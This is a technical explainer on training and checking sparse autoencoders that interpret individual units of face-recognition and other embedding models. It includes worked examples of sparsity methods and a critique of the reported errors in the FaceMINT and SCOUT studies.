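# Sparse autoencoders for interpreting individual neurons in face and other embedding models

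## What embeddings are and why their single numbers are hard to read

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network produces for one input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a voice recording. Training gives similar inputs similar numbers, so software can search and match inputs with simple arithmetic. But nobody can tell what the 37th number in such a list stands for by looking at it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites an embedding as a few active units out of several thousand. Researchers then try to name each unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If the photographs that most activate a unit all show bald men, "baldness" is a reasonable first guess.

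Face recognition is a convenient test case because every input is a face in the same position and anyone can check a proposed name by eye. The two main studies come from the University of Ljubljana. In 2025, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues released *FaceMINT*, a software library for analyzing face recognition models in this way. In *SCOUT* (2026), Todorov, Rot and colleagues automated much of the naming.

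### From a photograph to a template

Biometrics researchers call the embedding of a face a template. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical way of producing one. Software locates five points on the face, normally the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and uses them to rotate, scale and crop the picture to 112 by 112 pixels. A convolutional network then reduces the crop's 37,632 colour values to 512 numbers. The system scales these to form a vector of length one, so every template lies on a sphere in 512-dimensional space. Many recent models share this layout, according to *IDFace* (2025).

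Comparing two faces then means measuring the angle between two templates. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for vectors x and y of length one is just

x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x₅₁₂y₅₁₂.

The similarity equals 1 when the templates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The system accepts a pair as the same person if the similarity exceeds a threshold. To identify an unknown face, a server finds the nearest template in its database and returns that person's identifier, or a rejection if that template is too far away. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine users. Todorov and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of pairs showing different people were accepted. At that setting, their four recognition models wrongly rejected between 0.20% and 0.33% of same-person pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard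 set of 13,233 photographs.

Training assigns no meaning to any of the 512 numbers. The network learns to classify a large collection of images by person, for instance 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. Each person gets a reference direction on the sphere, and the training loss falls as an image's template moves towards its own person's direction and away from everyone else's. ArcFace makes the task harder by adding 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between a template and the correct direction before scoring it, so an image 30 degrees off scores as if it were 59 degrees off. The network can only compensate by placing each person's templates closer together. After training, engineers discard the reference directions and keep the network. In one of the models that Deng and colleagues measured, the templates of LFW images lay on average 28 degrees from their own person's centre,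 while each centre lay on average 67 degrees from the nearest other centre.

The same approach works on other signals too. *On Training Targets and Activation Functions for Deep Representation Learning* (2022) applies the ArcFace loss to recognising speakers by voice, and *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026) applies it to recognising people by their heart traces. Text embeddings put passages close together when their meanings are related, and *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) examines search systems that use them to match queries to documents. Image-text models such as OpenAI's CLIP train an image network and a text network together, so that a picture's embedding is close to its caption's. A user can then score how well any photograph matches any phrase.

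### Why one coordinate means nothing by itself

Take every template in a database and rotate the whole set about the centre of the sphere. All 512 coordinates of every face change. No angle between two templates does, because for a rotation matrix R

(Rx)·(Ry) = xᵀRᵀRy = x·y.

The rotated system accepts and rejects exactly the same pairs as before, so you can't tell from its behaviour that the coordinates have changed. If coordinate 37 had tracked beards, it would now track a mixture of features.

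Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument about word embeddings in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They say such a space has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture singles out its axes. The ArcFace loss doesn't single out axes either, since it depends only on the angles between templates and reference directions, which stay the same when both are rotated together. The last layer of the ArcFace network does normalise each coordinate separately, so the axes aren't wholly arbitrary, but this only evens out how widely the coordinates vary and gives us no reason to expect any of them to follow a concept.

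In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the variation in each of a face network's 512 coordinates a given property explains, using about 22,000 images of 3,531 people. Identity explained 69% on average, and at least 66% in every coordinate. Gender explained 0.45% and viewpoint 0.2%. Yet all 512 coordinates together predicted gender correctly 91% of the time and the angle of the head to within 7.4 degrees, so this information was spread thinly over many coordinates. Identity was spread just as widely. Sixteen coordinates picked at random still separated same-person from different-person pairs with a score of 0.95 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing), two scored 0.72, and it didn't matter which ones were picked. Parde and colleagues write that, for the purposes of the network, "any orthogonal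 basis is as good as any other".

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence to the contrary in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*. They found a subset of units in a face network that are selective for identities, and showed that these units matter for recognition. Parde and colleagues had already suggested that such findings arise because identity affects every coordinate so strongly that most will look tuned to certain people if a researcher compares only high responses with low ones. Even when a unit is truly selective, researchers still have to work out what the faces that strongly activate it have in common.

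### Looking for directions

A template contains readable information. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict 113 attributes from only the templates produced by the recognition models FaceNet and ArcFace. For 39 attributes, the network exceeded 90% balanced accuracy (which weighs rare answers as heavily as common ones) on the templates of at least one model. For another 35, it did so only on the half of the images where it was most confident. From ArcFace templates of celebrity photographs, it detected baldness with 94% accuracy, hats with 93% and eyeglasses with 91%. A recognition system should ignore all three, yet they were easier to predict than the shape of the nose or mouth, which it should use.

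The 113 attributes include some duplicates, because 40 labels come from one dataset and 73 from another, and several, such as eyeglasses, appear in both. The prediction network had several layers, so its success shows that the embedding contains the information but not where in the embedding it is.

If coordinates don't hold the concepts, directions might. In 2024 Plesh, Križaj and colleagues, in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, tried three ways of finding them:

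- Paste one region, such as the nose, from many donor photographs into the same host face. Compute the templates of the composites, subtract the average for each host, and run principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axes along which a set of points varies most. Only the nose differs between composites of one host, so the leading axes describe noses.
- Average the templates of faces with some attribute, say a smile, and subtract the average template of neutral faces.
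- Fit a linear regression that predicts the attribute from the template, and use its coefficients as the direction.

To see what a direction does, the researchers added it to a template and had a decoder network turn the result back into a picture. Some directions changed one part of the face, while others changed pose or expression consistently across different people. This is good evidence that at least some concepts lie along straight lines in template space. The approach is limited because a researcher has to choose the region or attribute first, and the averaging method also needs controlled photographs with a neutral version for comparison. Manojlovska, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025) match templates to phrases instead in *Interpreting Face Recognition Templates using Natural Language Descriptions*, but the phrases also come from a list written beforehand.

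### More concepts than coordinates

PCA finds a better rotation of the axes without needing labels. When Parde and colleagues ran it on their templates, identity fell mostly into the first 150 or so axes, gender into roughly the next 50 and viewpoint into the rest. But rotating a 512-dimensional space yields only 512 axes, all at right angles. A network may store more than 512 concepts by using overlapping directions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition.

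Two dimensions are enough to see how. Suppose a model has only two coordinates and has to store three concepts. It can space them 120 degrees apart:

| Concept | Coordinates | After a 30-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Beard | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.87, 0.50) |
| Glasses | (−0.50, 0.87) | (−0.87, 0.50) |
| Hat | (−0.50, −0.87) | (0.00, −1.00) |

A first coordinate of −0.50 could mean glasses or a hat. After the rotation, the cosine similarity between any two concepts is still −0.5, but now a second coordinate of 0.50 could mean a beard or glasses. No rotation can give each of the three concepts its own axis, because there are only two axes.

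The concepts can still be recovered by taking the dot product of a face's vector with each of the three directions and discarding the negative scores. A face with only glasses scores −0.5 for beard, 1 for glasses and −0.5 for hat, so only glasses remain. A face with both a beard and glasses has the vector (0.50, 0.87), the sum of the two directions, and scores 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the method still picks out the right two. A face with all three has the vector (0, 0), the same as a face with none of them, so the scheme works only if most concepts are absent from most inputs.

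Elhage and colleagues found arrangements like this in small networks they trained on synthetic data to compress five features, some more important than others, into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, as a pentagon. Spaces with many dimensions have far more room, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the dimension. But storing features in overlapping directions causes interference, a faint false signal for every feature that overlaps with one that is present.

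Superposition in face templates is a hypothesis. The 74 attributes that Terhörst's team could predict could each have their own coordinate in a 512-coordinate template, though the list is presumably incomplete. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear which of their findings carry over from toy networks to real ones. Their toy networks also filter out interference with a nonlinear step. A recognition system that compares templates by cosine similarity alone has no such step, so the case for superposition may be weaker for templates than for the inner layers of a language model.

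A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is one possible cause of it. Units can also be polysemantic because the concepts' directions are rotated relative to the coordinate axes, even when the space has enough dimensions to give each concept its own.

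### What a sparse autoencoder does about it

An SAE passes its input through a layer wider than the input and then rebuilds it, whereas an ordinary autoencoder uses a narrower layer. The SAE's layer has 8,192 units in SCOUT and 65,536 in FaceMINT, and training allows only a small number of them to be active for any one template. Each unit has a fixed direction in template space. The SAE rebuilds the template by adding up the directions of the active units, each in proportion to how active the unit is. Training adjusts the directions until the rebuilt templates are close to the originals.

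*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approach assumes a dataset covers many concepts while any one item shows only a few. In the two-dimensional example, an SAE with three units can rebuild a face with glasses from a single unit if that unit's direction is the glasses direction. Any other direction would require more active units or produce a worse copy. Training the SAE to use few units at a time therefore pushes their directions towards the concepts, wherever the coordinate axes lie, and no one has to list the concepts first. There is no guarantee that every unit will end up with one meaning, and the SAE does not name the concepts.

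Papers on the subject use "neuron" and "feature" in several senses, so using a separate word for each thing avoids confusion. Rot and colleagues use "neuron" for both a number in the template and a unit of the SAE, and Peng and colleagues say they use "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" interchangeably. Elhage and colleagues reserve "neuron" for units whose axes the architecture singles out, which would exclude template coordinates. ArcFace uses "feature" to mean the entire embedding.

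| Term | Meaning | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | One number of the original embedding | Neuron, unit, dimension |
| Feature | One hidden unit of the SAE | Latent, sparse neuron, neuron |
| Dictionary vector | The direction a feature adds to the embedding when active | Basis vector |
| Activation | How strongly a feature responds to one input, zero for most inputs | Feature value |
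| Label | The short description a person or model gives a feature | Concept, interpretation |

### Where the method comes from

In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) converted word vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000, more than 90% of them zero. They used sparse coding, which solves for a dictionary of directions and a few weights per word without training an encoder network. To test whether the new numbers were easier to interpret, they showed three judges sets of five words. Four of the words ranked highest on one number in the vector, and the fifth was an intruder from the bottom half of the ranking. The judges identified the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones, compared with 20% for guessing. The sparse vectors were easier to interpret, but people still couldn't make sense of many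 of their dimensions.

In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to recover the separate senses of an ambiguous word from its single vector. The same year, Anant Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors rather than using sparse coding. The current wave of research began in 2023, when Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activations of language models and found features with descriptions as short as "Arabic text". In 2024, Charles O'Neill and colleagues extended the method to embeddings of whole passages.

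Work on faces followed that summer with the workshop paper *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rot and Grm, 2024). Rot and Grm turned face templates into sparse features and looked at the images that activated each feature most. FaceMINT widened the comparison to several kinds of SAE and two recognition models, but people still named the features. SCOUT instead starts with a phrase such as "bald person" and searches for the features that respond to it.

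## Training a sparse autoencoder on stored embeddings

In their face studies, Rot and colleagues and Todorov and colleagues first run a trained recognition model over every picture in a large collection and save the templates, which are lists of 512 numbers. They then train the autoencoder on these templates alone. The recognition model stays unchanged throughout.

### Preparing the templates

The faces are aligned first because recognition models are sensitive to misalignment. Rot and colleagues located the facial landmarks for this step with MTCNN, a widely used face detector. Both teams took their images from Glint360K, a public collection that combines several older ones and yields about 17 million templates. At four bytes per number, the templates take up about 35 gigabytes.

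Computing the templates once and storing them saves a lot of computation, because training uses each template many times. Rot's team tried 45 settings for each of two recognition models and trained for 10 epochs (passes through the dataset) with each setting. Without stored templates, each model would have had to process every picture 450 times instead of once.

Once the embeddings are stored, training the SAE takes little compute. An SAE with 8,192 features has about 8.4 million weights in two matrices, and Todorov and colleagues trained one in about 20 minutes on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The FaceMINT autoencoders have eight times as many features, and a training run took about two hours on the newer RTX 4090.

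The next step is to centre the templates by subtracting their average from each one. If the average isn't zero and is left in, the SAE has to rebuild it for every face. Removing it frees the features to describe how faces differ. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) makes the subtracted vector a trainable part of the SAE and starts it at the geometric median of a sample, the point with the smallest total distance to all the sampled vectors.

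Whether to scale templates to length one before training is a separate choice. Todorov's team used templates of length one, which is all a recognition system needs for cosine similarity. Rot's team appears to have kept the original lengths for AdaFace, since the templates they report on have lengths of about 20. Scaling discards some information about photograph quality, which correlates with template length in both of Rot's recognition models. But without scaling, some settings are harder to carry over from one model to another. With the L1 penalty described below, for example, templates twice as long need a penalty twice as heavy to give the same result.

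### Encoder, decoder and loss

For a template x and a dictionary of M features, the SAE computes

s = W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc

z = σ(s)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line computes a score for each feature by taking the dot product of the centred template with that feature's row of 512 weights in W_enc, then adding the feature's offset. The function σ sets most scores to zero, and the sparsity methods differ mainly in how it does so. The resulting numbers, z, are the activations. The last line multiplies each dictionary vector, a column of W_dec, by its activation, sums the results and adds the centre back. The dictionary vectors usually have length one, so a feature with an activation of 0.5 moves the rebuilt template by a distance of 0.5.

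Training minimises a loss with up to three terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z) + αL_aux

The loss has three terms. The first is the squared distance between the template and its copy. The second penalises activity, and some methods leave it out. The third revives dead features. In each training step, the software computes the average loss over a batch of templates, often a few thousand, and changes the weights slightly to lower it. It then rescales the dictionary vectors to length one.

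Without a limit on feature activity, an SAE with 1,024 features could copy any template perfectly by using one feature for the positive values of each coordinate and another for the negative values. Each feature would then be as hard to interpret as the coordinate it copied.

### One template worked by hand

This example uses an embedding of three numbers, x = (0.5, 0.6, 1.0), and an SAE with five features and b_pre = (0.1, 0.2, 0.1). To keep the arithmetic short, each feature's encoder row equals its dictionary vector, and b_enc is zero. Gao and colleagues start training from a similar arrangement, with each encoder row parallel to its dictionary vector. The sparsity rule is TopK with k = 2, which keeps the two highest scores and sets the rest to zero.

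Subtracting b_pre from x gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.9). The score of feature 4, for example, is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.56.

| Feature | Dictionary vector | Score | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −0.48 | 0 |

The decoder adds up the two active features and the centre:

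x̂ = 0.90 × (0, 0, 1) + 0.56 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) = (0.436, 0.648, 1.0)

The reconstruction differs from the input by x − x̂ = (0.064, −0.048, 0), so the squared error is 0.064² + 0.048² = 0.0064. Software often divides this by the number of coordinates, which gives 0.0021.

With k = 1, only feature 3 would remain and the error would rise to 0.32. Keeping all four positive scores would give a similar error of 0.31, because features 1, 2 and 4 overlap and would add the same part of the template twice. Training can reduce this double counting by moving the encoder rows away from the dictionary vectors.

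The error also determines what the SAE learns from this template. A training step moves the dictionary vectors of features 3 and 4 slightly towards the missing part. The reconstruction error doesn't change the vectors of features 1, 2 and 5, because those features contributed nothing to the copy.

### Ways of forcing sparsity

The L1 penalty is the oldest method in the current literature. The function σ is a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the loss includes λ times the sum of the activations. Penalising the number of active features, L0, would be more direct, but a count changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

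The L1 penalty makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) illustrates this with a single feature that should reproduce the value 1. The loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the activation is 0.5, and a feature that should reproduce 0.4 would not activate at all. If every activation of a feature shrinks by the same amount, the images that activate it most stay in the same order. Shrinkage therefore harms the rebuilt templates more than it harms the ranking, although faint instances of a concept do disappear.

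Gao and colleagues tested whether the activations in trained autoencoders were too low. They kept the same features active but recomputed the activations to reconstruct the input as closely as possible. The activations tended to rise in the L1 autoencoders but not in the TopK ones, which shows that the L1 activations had been too low.

SAEs trained with an L1 penalty need dictionary vectors of fixed length. Otherwise, halving every activation and doubling every dictionary vector would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The user also has to choose the penalty's weight, λ, and must train the SAE to find out how many features a given λ leaves active.

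A gated SAE determines whether a feature is active separately from how strongly. It computes two scores per feature from the same weights, with different scales and offsets. If the gate score is positive, the activation is the ReLU of the other score; otherwise it is zero. The penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pulls down the activation. Because a yes-or-no gate has no useful gradient, the penalty acts on the size of the positive gate scores. Another loss term trains those scores to rebuild the template through a frozen copy of the decoder, so the gate learns to open for features that help rebuild it.

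Training a gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation per step than training a standard one, and λ is still the setting to tune. On language models, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that gated SAEs needed about half as many active features for comparable reconstruction.

TopK, the rule in the worked example, needs no sparsity penalty because the user sets the number of active features directly. The loss is just the reconstruction error plus the term for dead features. The drawback is that a plain frontal portrait gets exactly as many features as a face with a hat, sunglasses and a microphone, which Gao and colleagues say is probably suboptimal.

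They also warn against a large k. Reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of coordinates, because about that many well-chosen directions can rebuild any vector, even if the directions are meaningless. In their tests on GPT-2, whose internal vectors have 768 numbers, results got worse at k = 512 and the features became active on a large share of inputs. This matters for FaceMINT because the k of 400 it uses for AdaFace, though under 1% of its 65,536 features, is 78% of the template's 512 coordinates.

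JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, start from the observation that a feature's score may be high when its concept is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. A ReLU lets those low positive scores through. Lowering the feature's offset would remove them, but it would lower the genuine activations too. JumpReLU sets any score below a positive threshold θ to zero and leaves the others exactly as they are:

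JumpReLU(s) = s if s > θ, and 0 otherwise.

With θ = 0.5 for every feature, JumpReLU would give the same result as TopK in the worked example, because it keeps 0.90 and 0.56 and sets both scores of 0.40 to zero. In their review of earlier work, Rot and colleagues mistakenly say that JumpReLU reroutes negative inputs through a low-rank transformation. The original function does not do this, and they define it correctly where they describe their own library.

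The JumpReLU loss penalises the number of active features directly, adding λ for each one. For a single template, a small change to a threshold θ usually changes nothing, so there is no gradient. Across many templates, however, raising the threshold switches off the activations just above it. Training estimates the average effect from scores within a narrow window around θ. The threshold goes up if those borderline activations reduce the error by less than λ on average, and down if they reduce it by more. The user has to set λ and the width of the window. As with L1, reaching a particular number of active features takes several training runs.

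BatchTopK, described in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the n × k highest scores across a batch of n inputs. The average number of features per input is therefore chosen in advance, but each input can keep more or fewer. Suppose a batch contains the template from the worked example and a second one whose positive scores are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. With k = 2, the four highest scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the first template keeps one feature and the second keeps three.

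This makes a template's activations depend on the other templates in its batch, so they would be useless for analysing a single face. After training, a fixed threshold therefore replaces the selection. Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest activation kept in each of many batches (0.6 in the example) and use the average as the threshold. The SAE then works like JumpReLU, but with one threshold for all features. SCOUT uses BatchTopK with such a threshold, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains all its SAEs that way.

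Bussmann's team found that BatchTopK reconstructed vectors from two language models better than TopK did with the same average number of active features. Better reconstruction doesn't imply more readable features, though, and the team did not test readability. The choice of method seems to matter less for readability, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared randomly chosen features from gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders and found them similarly interpretable. For naming features, then, the best reason to prefer BatchTopK is that it reaches the chosen sparsity in one run while still letting the number of active features vary from face to face. Peng and colleagues expect the preferred design to keep changing.

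### Dead features

The worked example also shows how a feature can die. Training to reduce the reconstruction error changes only the active features. If a feature's score is too low to activate it for any template, this training never raises the score, and the feature takes up space in the dictionary without being used. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures.

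They use two. One is to start training with encoder rows that point the same way as the dictionary vectors, so that each feature initially responds to the direction it adds. The other is the auxiliary loss, L_aux. It takes the part of the input that the active features failed to rebuild, e = x − x̂, and asks the dead features to rebuild that:

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

Here ê is the sum of the highest-scoring dead features (typically 512), each multiplied by its score. Suppose feature 1 in the example were dead. Its score is 0.40, so it would contribute (0.4, 0, 0) as an estimate of the missing part (0.064, −0.048, 0). The estimate is poor, but training can now use its error to adjust the feature's weights. Over many templates, the feature moves towards something that the active features tend to leave out, until it starts to score high enough to become active. The auxiliary loss has a small weight,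 typically α = 1/32, and adds about 10% to the computation.

With both measures, only 7% of the features in a 16-million-feature SAE died. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) still uses the same auxiliary loss, and in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), no run had more than 3 dead features out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint. Todorov's team also used the auxiliary loss and ended up with no dead features.

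Training software can't check the whole dataset before labeling a feature dead, so it uses a cutoff, commonly 10 million consecutive inputs without an activation. That is less than one epoch of Glint360K, so a feature for something very rare could be labeled dead during training and still activate on a few images in the dataset.

An older remedy is resampling, which gives dead features new starting weights at intervals. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) uses it on an SAE with 1,024 features, replacing at most 2% of them every 10 epochs from epoch 20.

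Neither remedy guarantees a dictionary free of dead features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data with known features, found that dead features increased when only about 15 features were active per input, even with the auxiliary loss. Most of these dead features still activated occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. Setting k very low can therefore leave more features dead.

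### The settings of the two face studies

| | Rot and colleagues, FaceMINT | Todorov and colleagues, SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| Images for the SAE | Glint360K | Glint360K, about 17 million templates |
| Recognition models | AdaFace (convolutional), SwinFace (transformer) | Two convolutional models and two transformers |
| Template | 512 numbers, apparently unscaled for AdaFace | 512 numbers, length one |
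| Features | 65,536 (128 per coordinate) | 8,192 (16 per coordinate) |
| SAE type | L1, gated, TopK, JumpReLU | BatchTopK |
| Active features per template | 200 to 941, depending on type and model | 32 on average |
| Training time | About 2 hours per run, RTX 4090 | About 20 minutes, RTX 3090 |

SCOUT's four recognition models differ in design, training loss and training data:

| Model | Network | Loss | Training images |
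|---|---|---|---|
| ADA-iR50 | iResNet-50, convolutional | AdaFace | MS1MV2 |
| ARC-iR100 | iResNet-100, convolutional | ArcFace | WebFace42M |
| ADA-ViT | ViT-Base, transformer | AdaFace | WebFace4M |
| SWIN-T | Swin-Tiny, transformer | CosFace | MS1MV2 |

AdaFace and CosFace, like the related ArcFace loss, enforce a margin between people, but AdaFace adapts it to image quality. Because the four models have so little in common, a procedure that works on all of them is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one. The table also shows that the SAE can be trained on different pictures from those used to train the recognition model. These pictures must include the concepts of interest, since no feature can form for something absent from the templates.

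Rot and colleagues searched over one sparsity setting for each type of SAE. They kept these values, with the resulting number of active features in brackets:

| Type | Values tried | SwinFace | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | λ from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ (206) | 10⁻⁴ (445) |
| Gated | λ from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁸ (301) | 10⁻⁷ (342) |
| TopK | k from 50 to 10,000 | 200 (200) | 400 (400) |
| JumpReLU | λ from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ (245) | 10⁻⁸ (941) |

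The useful λ differs by a factor of up to 10,000 between methods, so a value that works for one is a poor guide for another. Rot's team chose λ for near-perfect reconstruction, which favours many active features. In the JumpReLU SAE for AdaFace, a template activates 941 features, almost twice as many as it has coordinates. That is a small share of the dictionary but too many for a short description of a face. SCOUT accepted much less accurate reconstructions to get down to about 32 features per face.

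### How large a dictionary

A larger dictionary has room for more concepts, including rare ones, and it reconstructs embeddings more accurately. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Charles O'Neill and colleagues found that the reconstruction error for text embeddings fell in proportion to M^−0.12 up to M^−0.17, where M is the dictionary size, depending on k and the texts. If the same held for faces, going from SCOUT's 8,192 features to FaceMINT's 65,536 at the same k would reduce the error by 22 to 30%. Gao and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries generally did better on measures other than reconstruction, such as whether a single feature tracks a known concept.

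Lower error is weak evidence by itself, however. Gao's team point out that an SAE of unlimited size could rebuild every input perfectly with a single active feature, by having a feature for every possible input. With faces, each feature would then stand for one photograph. A less extreme but real risk is that features will each respond to one person, because identity accounts for most of the variation in a template and a large dictionary has room for such features.

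Large dictionaries also tend to break up general concepts. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe three ways in which this happens:

- Splitting replaces a general feature with several narrow ones. A feature for punctuation marks becomes one for commas, one for full stops and one for question marks.
- Absorption leaves a hole in a general feature. In a small language model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which responded to "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. With 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate Lily feature had taken over that case.
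- Composition merges independent concepts, such as "red" and "triangle", into a feature for red triangles.

All three reduce the number of active features, so the sparsity rule favors them. The same could happen in face dictionaries. A feature for eyeglasses might stop responding to sunglasses, and a person looking at its top images would see only eyeglasses and miss the gap. Composition could explain a feature such as FaceMINT's "bald white men", although the recognition model itself may represent that combination as a unit.

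A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is designed to prevent this. It orders the features and requires the first group to rebuild the input alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + αL_aux

where x̂ₘ is the copy made with only the first m features. The early features have to cover every input with few dictionary vectors, which pushes them towards general concepts, and the later ones can add detail. The user has to choose the group sizes. Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption and composition on a language model, at the price of slightly worse reconstruction.

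*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nesting doesn't guarantee the same features from one training run to the next, and *SynthSAEBench* found that dead features are especially common in Matryoshka autoencoders. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses the same name for a different design, which nests several values of k instead of several dictionary sizes. Neither face study tried either version.

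Zaigrajew's team also give reason to doubt that more features mean more named concepts. They matched features of CLIP embeddings to words from a fixed list and applied strict checks to the matches. In TopK autoencoders with k = 32, 216 features passed with a dictionary of 6,144, 197 with 12,288 and 203 with 24,576. The test could only count concepts on the word list, so the larger dictionaries may contain others.

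Todorov and colleagues chose 8,192 features because they wanted a dictionary that was quick to search, with stable and varied directions, and didn't need accurate reconstructions of the embeddings. Comparing their results with FaceMINT's doesn't show whether this was the better choice, because the two studies differ in k as well as in dictionary size. If k out of M features are active on each template, the average feature is active on a fraction k/M of the dataset. That fraction is 32/8,192 for SCOUT, or about 66,000 of the 17 million images, and 200/65,536 for FaceMINT's TopK SAE on SwinFace, or about 52,000. The average FaceMINT feature is only slightly rarer, despite the eightfold larger dictionary, because each face also activates about six times as many features.

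For a new project, the small dictionary is the more sensible starting point because it has fewer features to inspect and less room for features to split. The standard advice for language models is to train several sizes and compare them, which Bussmann and colleagues consider resource-intensive. With stored face templates and 20-minute runs, the comparison takes an afternoon.

### Saving the result

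The trained SAE consists of the two matrices, the offsets and any thresholds. It works only on templates prepared in the same way as the training templates, so the scaling rule has to go into the same file as the SAE.

It also makes sense to run every template through the SAE once and save the activations, since all later steps use them. A full table of 17 million images by 8,192 features would take about 560 gigabytes at four bytes per number, but almost all of it would be zeros because each image has only 32 active features. Saving only the non-zero activations, each with its feature number, takes about 4 gigabytes. Each row also needs the name of its photograph so that a researcher can trace a high activation back to the face that caused it.

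## Checking the autoencoder before reading its features

Training can finish without any warning and still produce an SAE that is useless for naming features. Its copies may be poor, it may activate too many features for any of them to be specific, or most of its dictionary may be dead. One pass over the stored templates gives four numbers that reveal these faults:

- The reconstruction error, or mean squared error (MSE), is the average squared difference between a template x and its copy x̂.
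- The cosine similarity between x and x̂ ignores length and measures only how far the copy has turned away from the original.
- L0 is the average number of features active on one template.
- The share of features alive is the fraction of the dictionary that activates at least once.

A failed autoencoder can look good on any one of these, so they make sense only together.

### Why a small error can mislead

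Todorov and colleagues report errors of 0.0006 to 0.0008 for SCOUT's four autoencoders and call them low. These errors are consistent with the cosine similarity they report, 0.774, only if they are averages over the 512 coordinates. The formula in their paper instead defines the error as the full squared distance between a template and its copy. Since the templates have length one, a squared distance of 0.0008 would give a cosine similarity of about 0.9996 or higher. If 0.0008 is an average, the full squared distance is 0.0008 × 512 = 0.41, so about 41% of the template's squared length is missing from the copy.

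The cosine similarity leads to the same answer. Training pushes each copy towards the best length for its direction, and at that length

‖x − x̂‖² = 1 − cos²(x, x̂).

For a similarity of 0.774 this gives 0.40. The two calculations agree for all four models:

| Model | Reported MSE | MSE × 512 | Cosine similarity | 1 − cos² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA-iR50 | 0.0008 | 0.41 | 0.774 | 0.40 |
| ADA-ViT | 0.0007 | 0.36 | 0.810 | 0.34 |
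| ARC-iR100 | 0.0008 | 0.41 | 0.769 | 0.41 |
| SWIN-T | 0.0006 | 0.31 | 0.828 | 0.31 |

A similarity of 0.774 corresponds to an angle of 39 degrees. For comparison, templates in one of Deng's ArcFace models lay on average 28 degrees from their own person's centre.

Dividing the error by that of a trivial answer avoids the confusion. The usual trivial answer is the average template x̄, returned for every input:

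share unexplained = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

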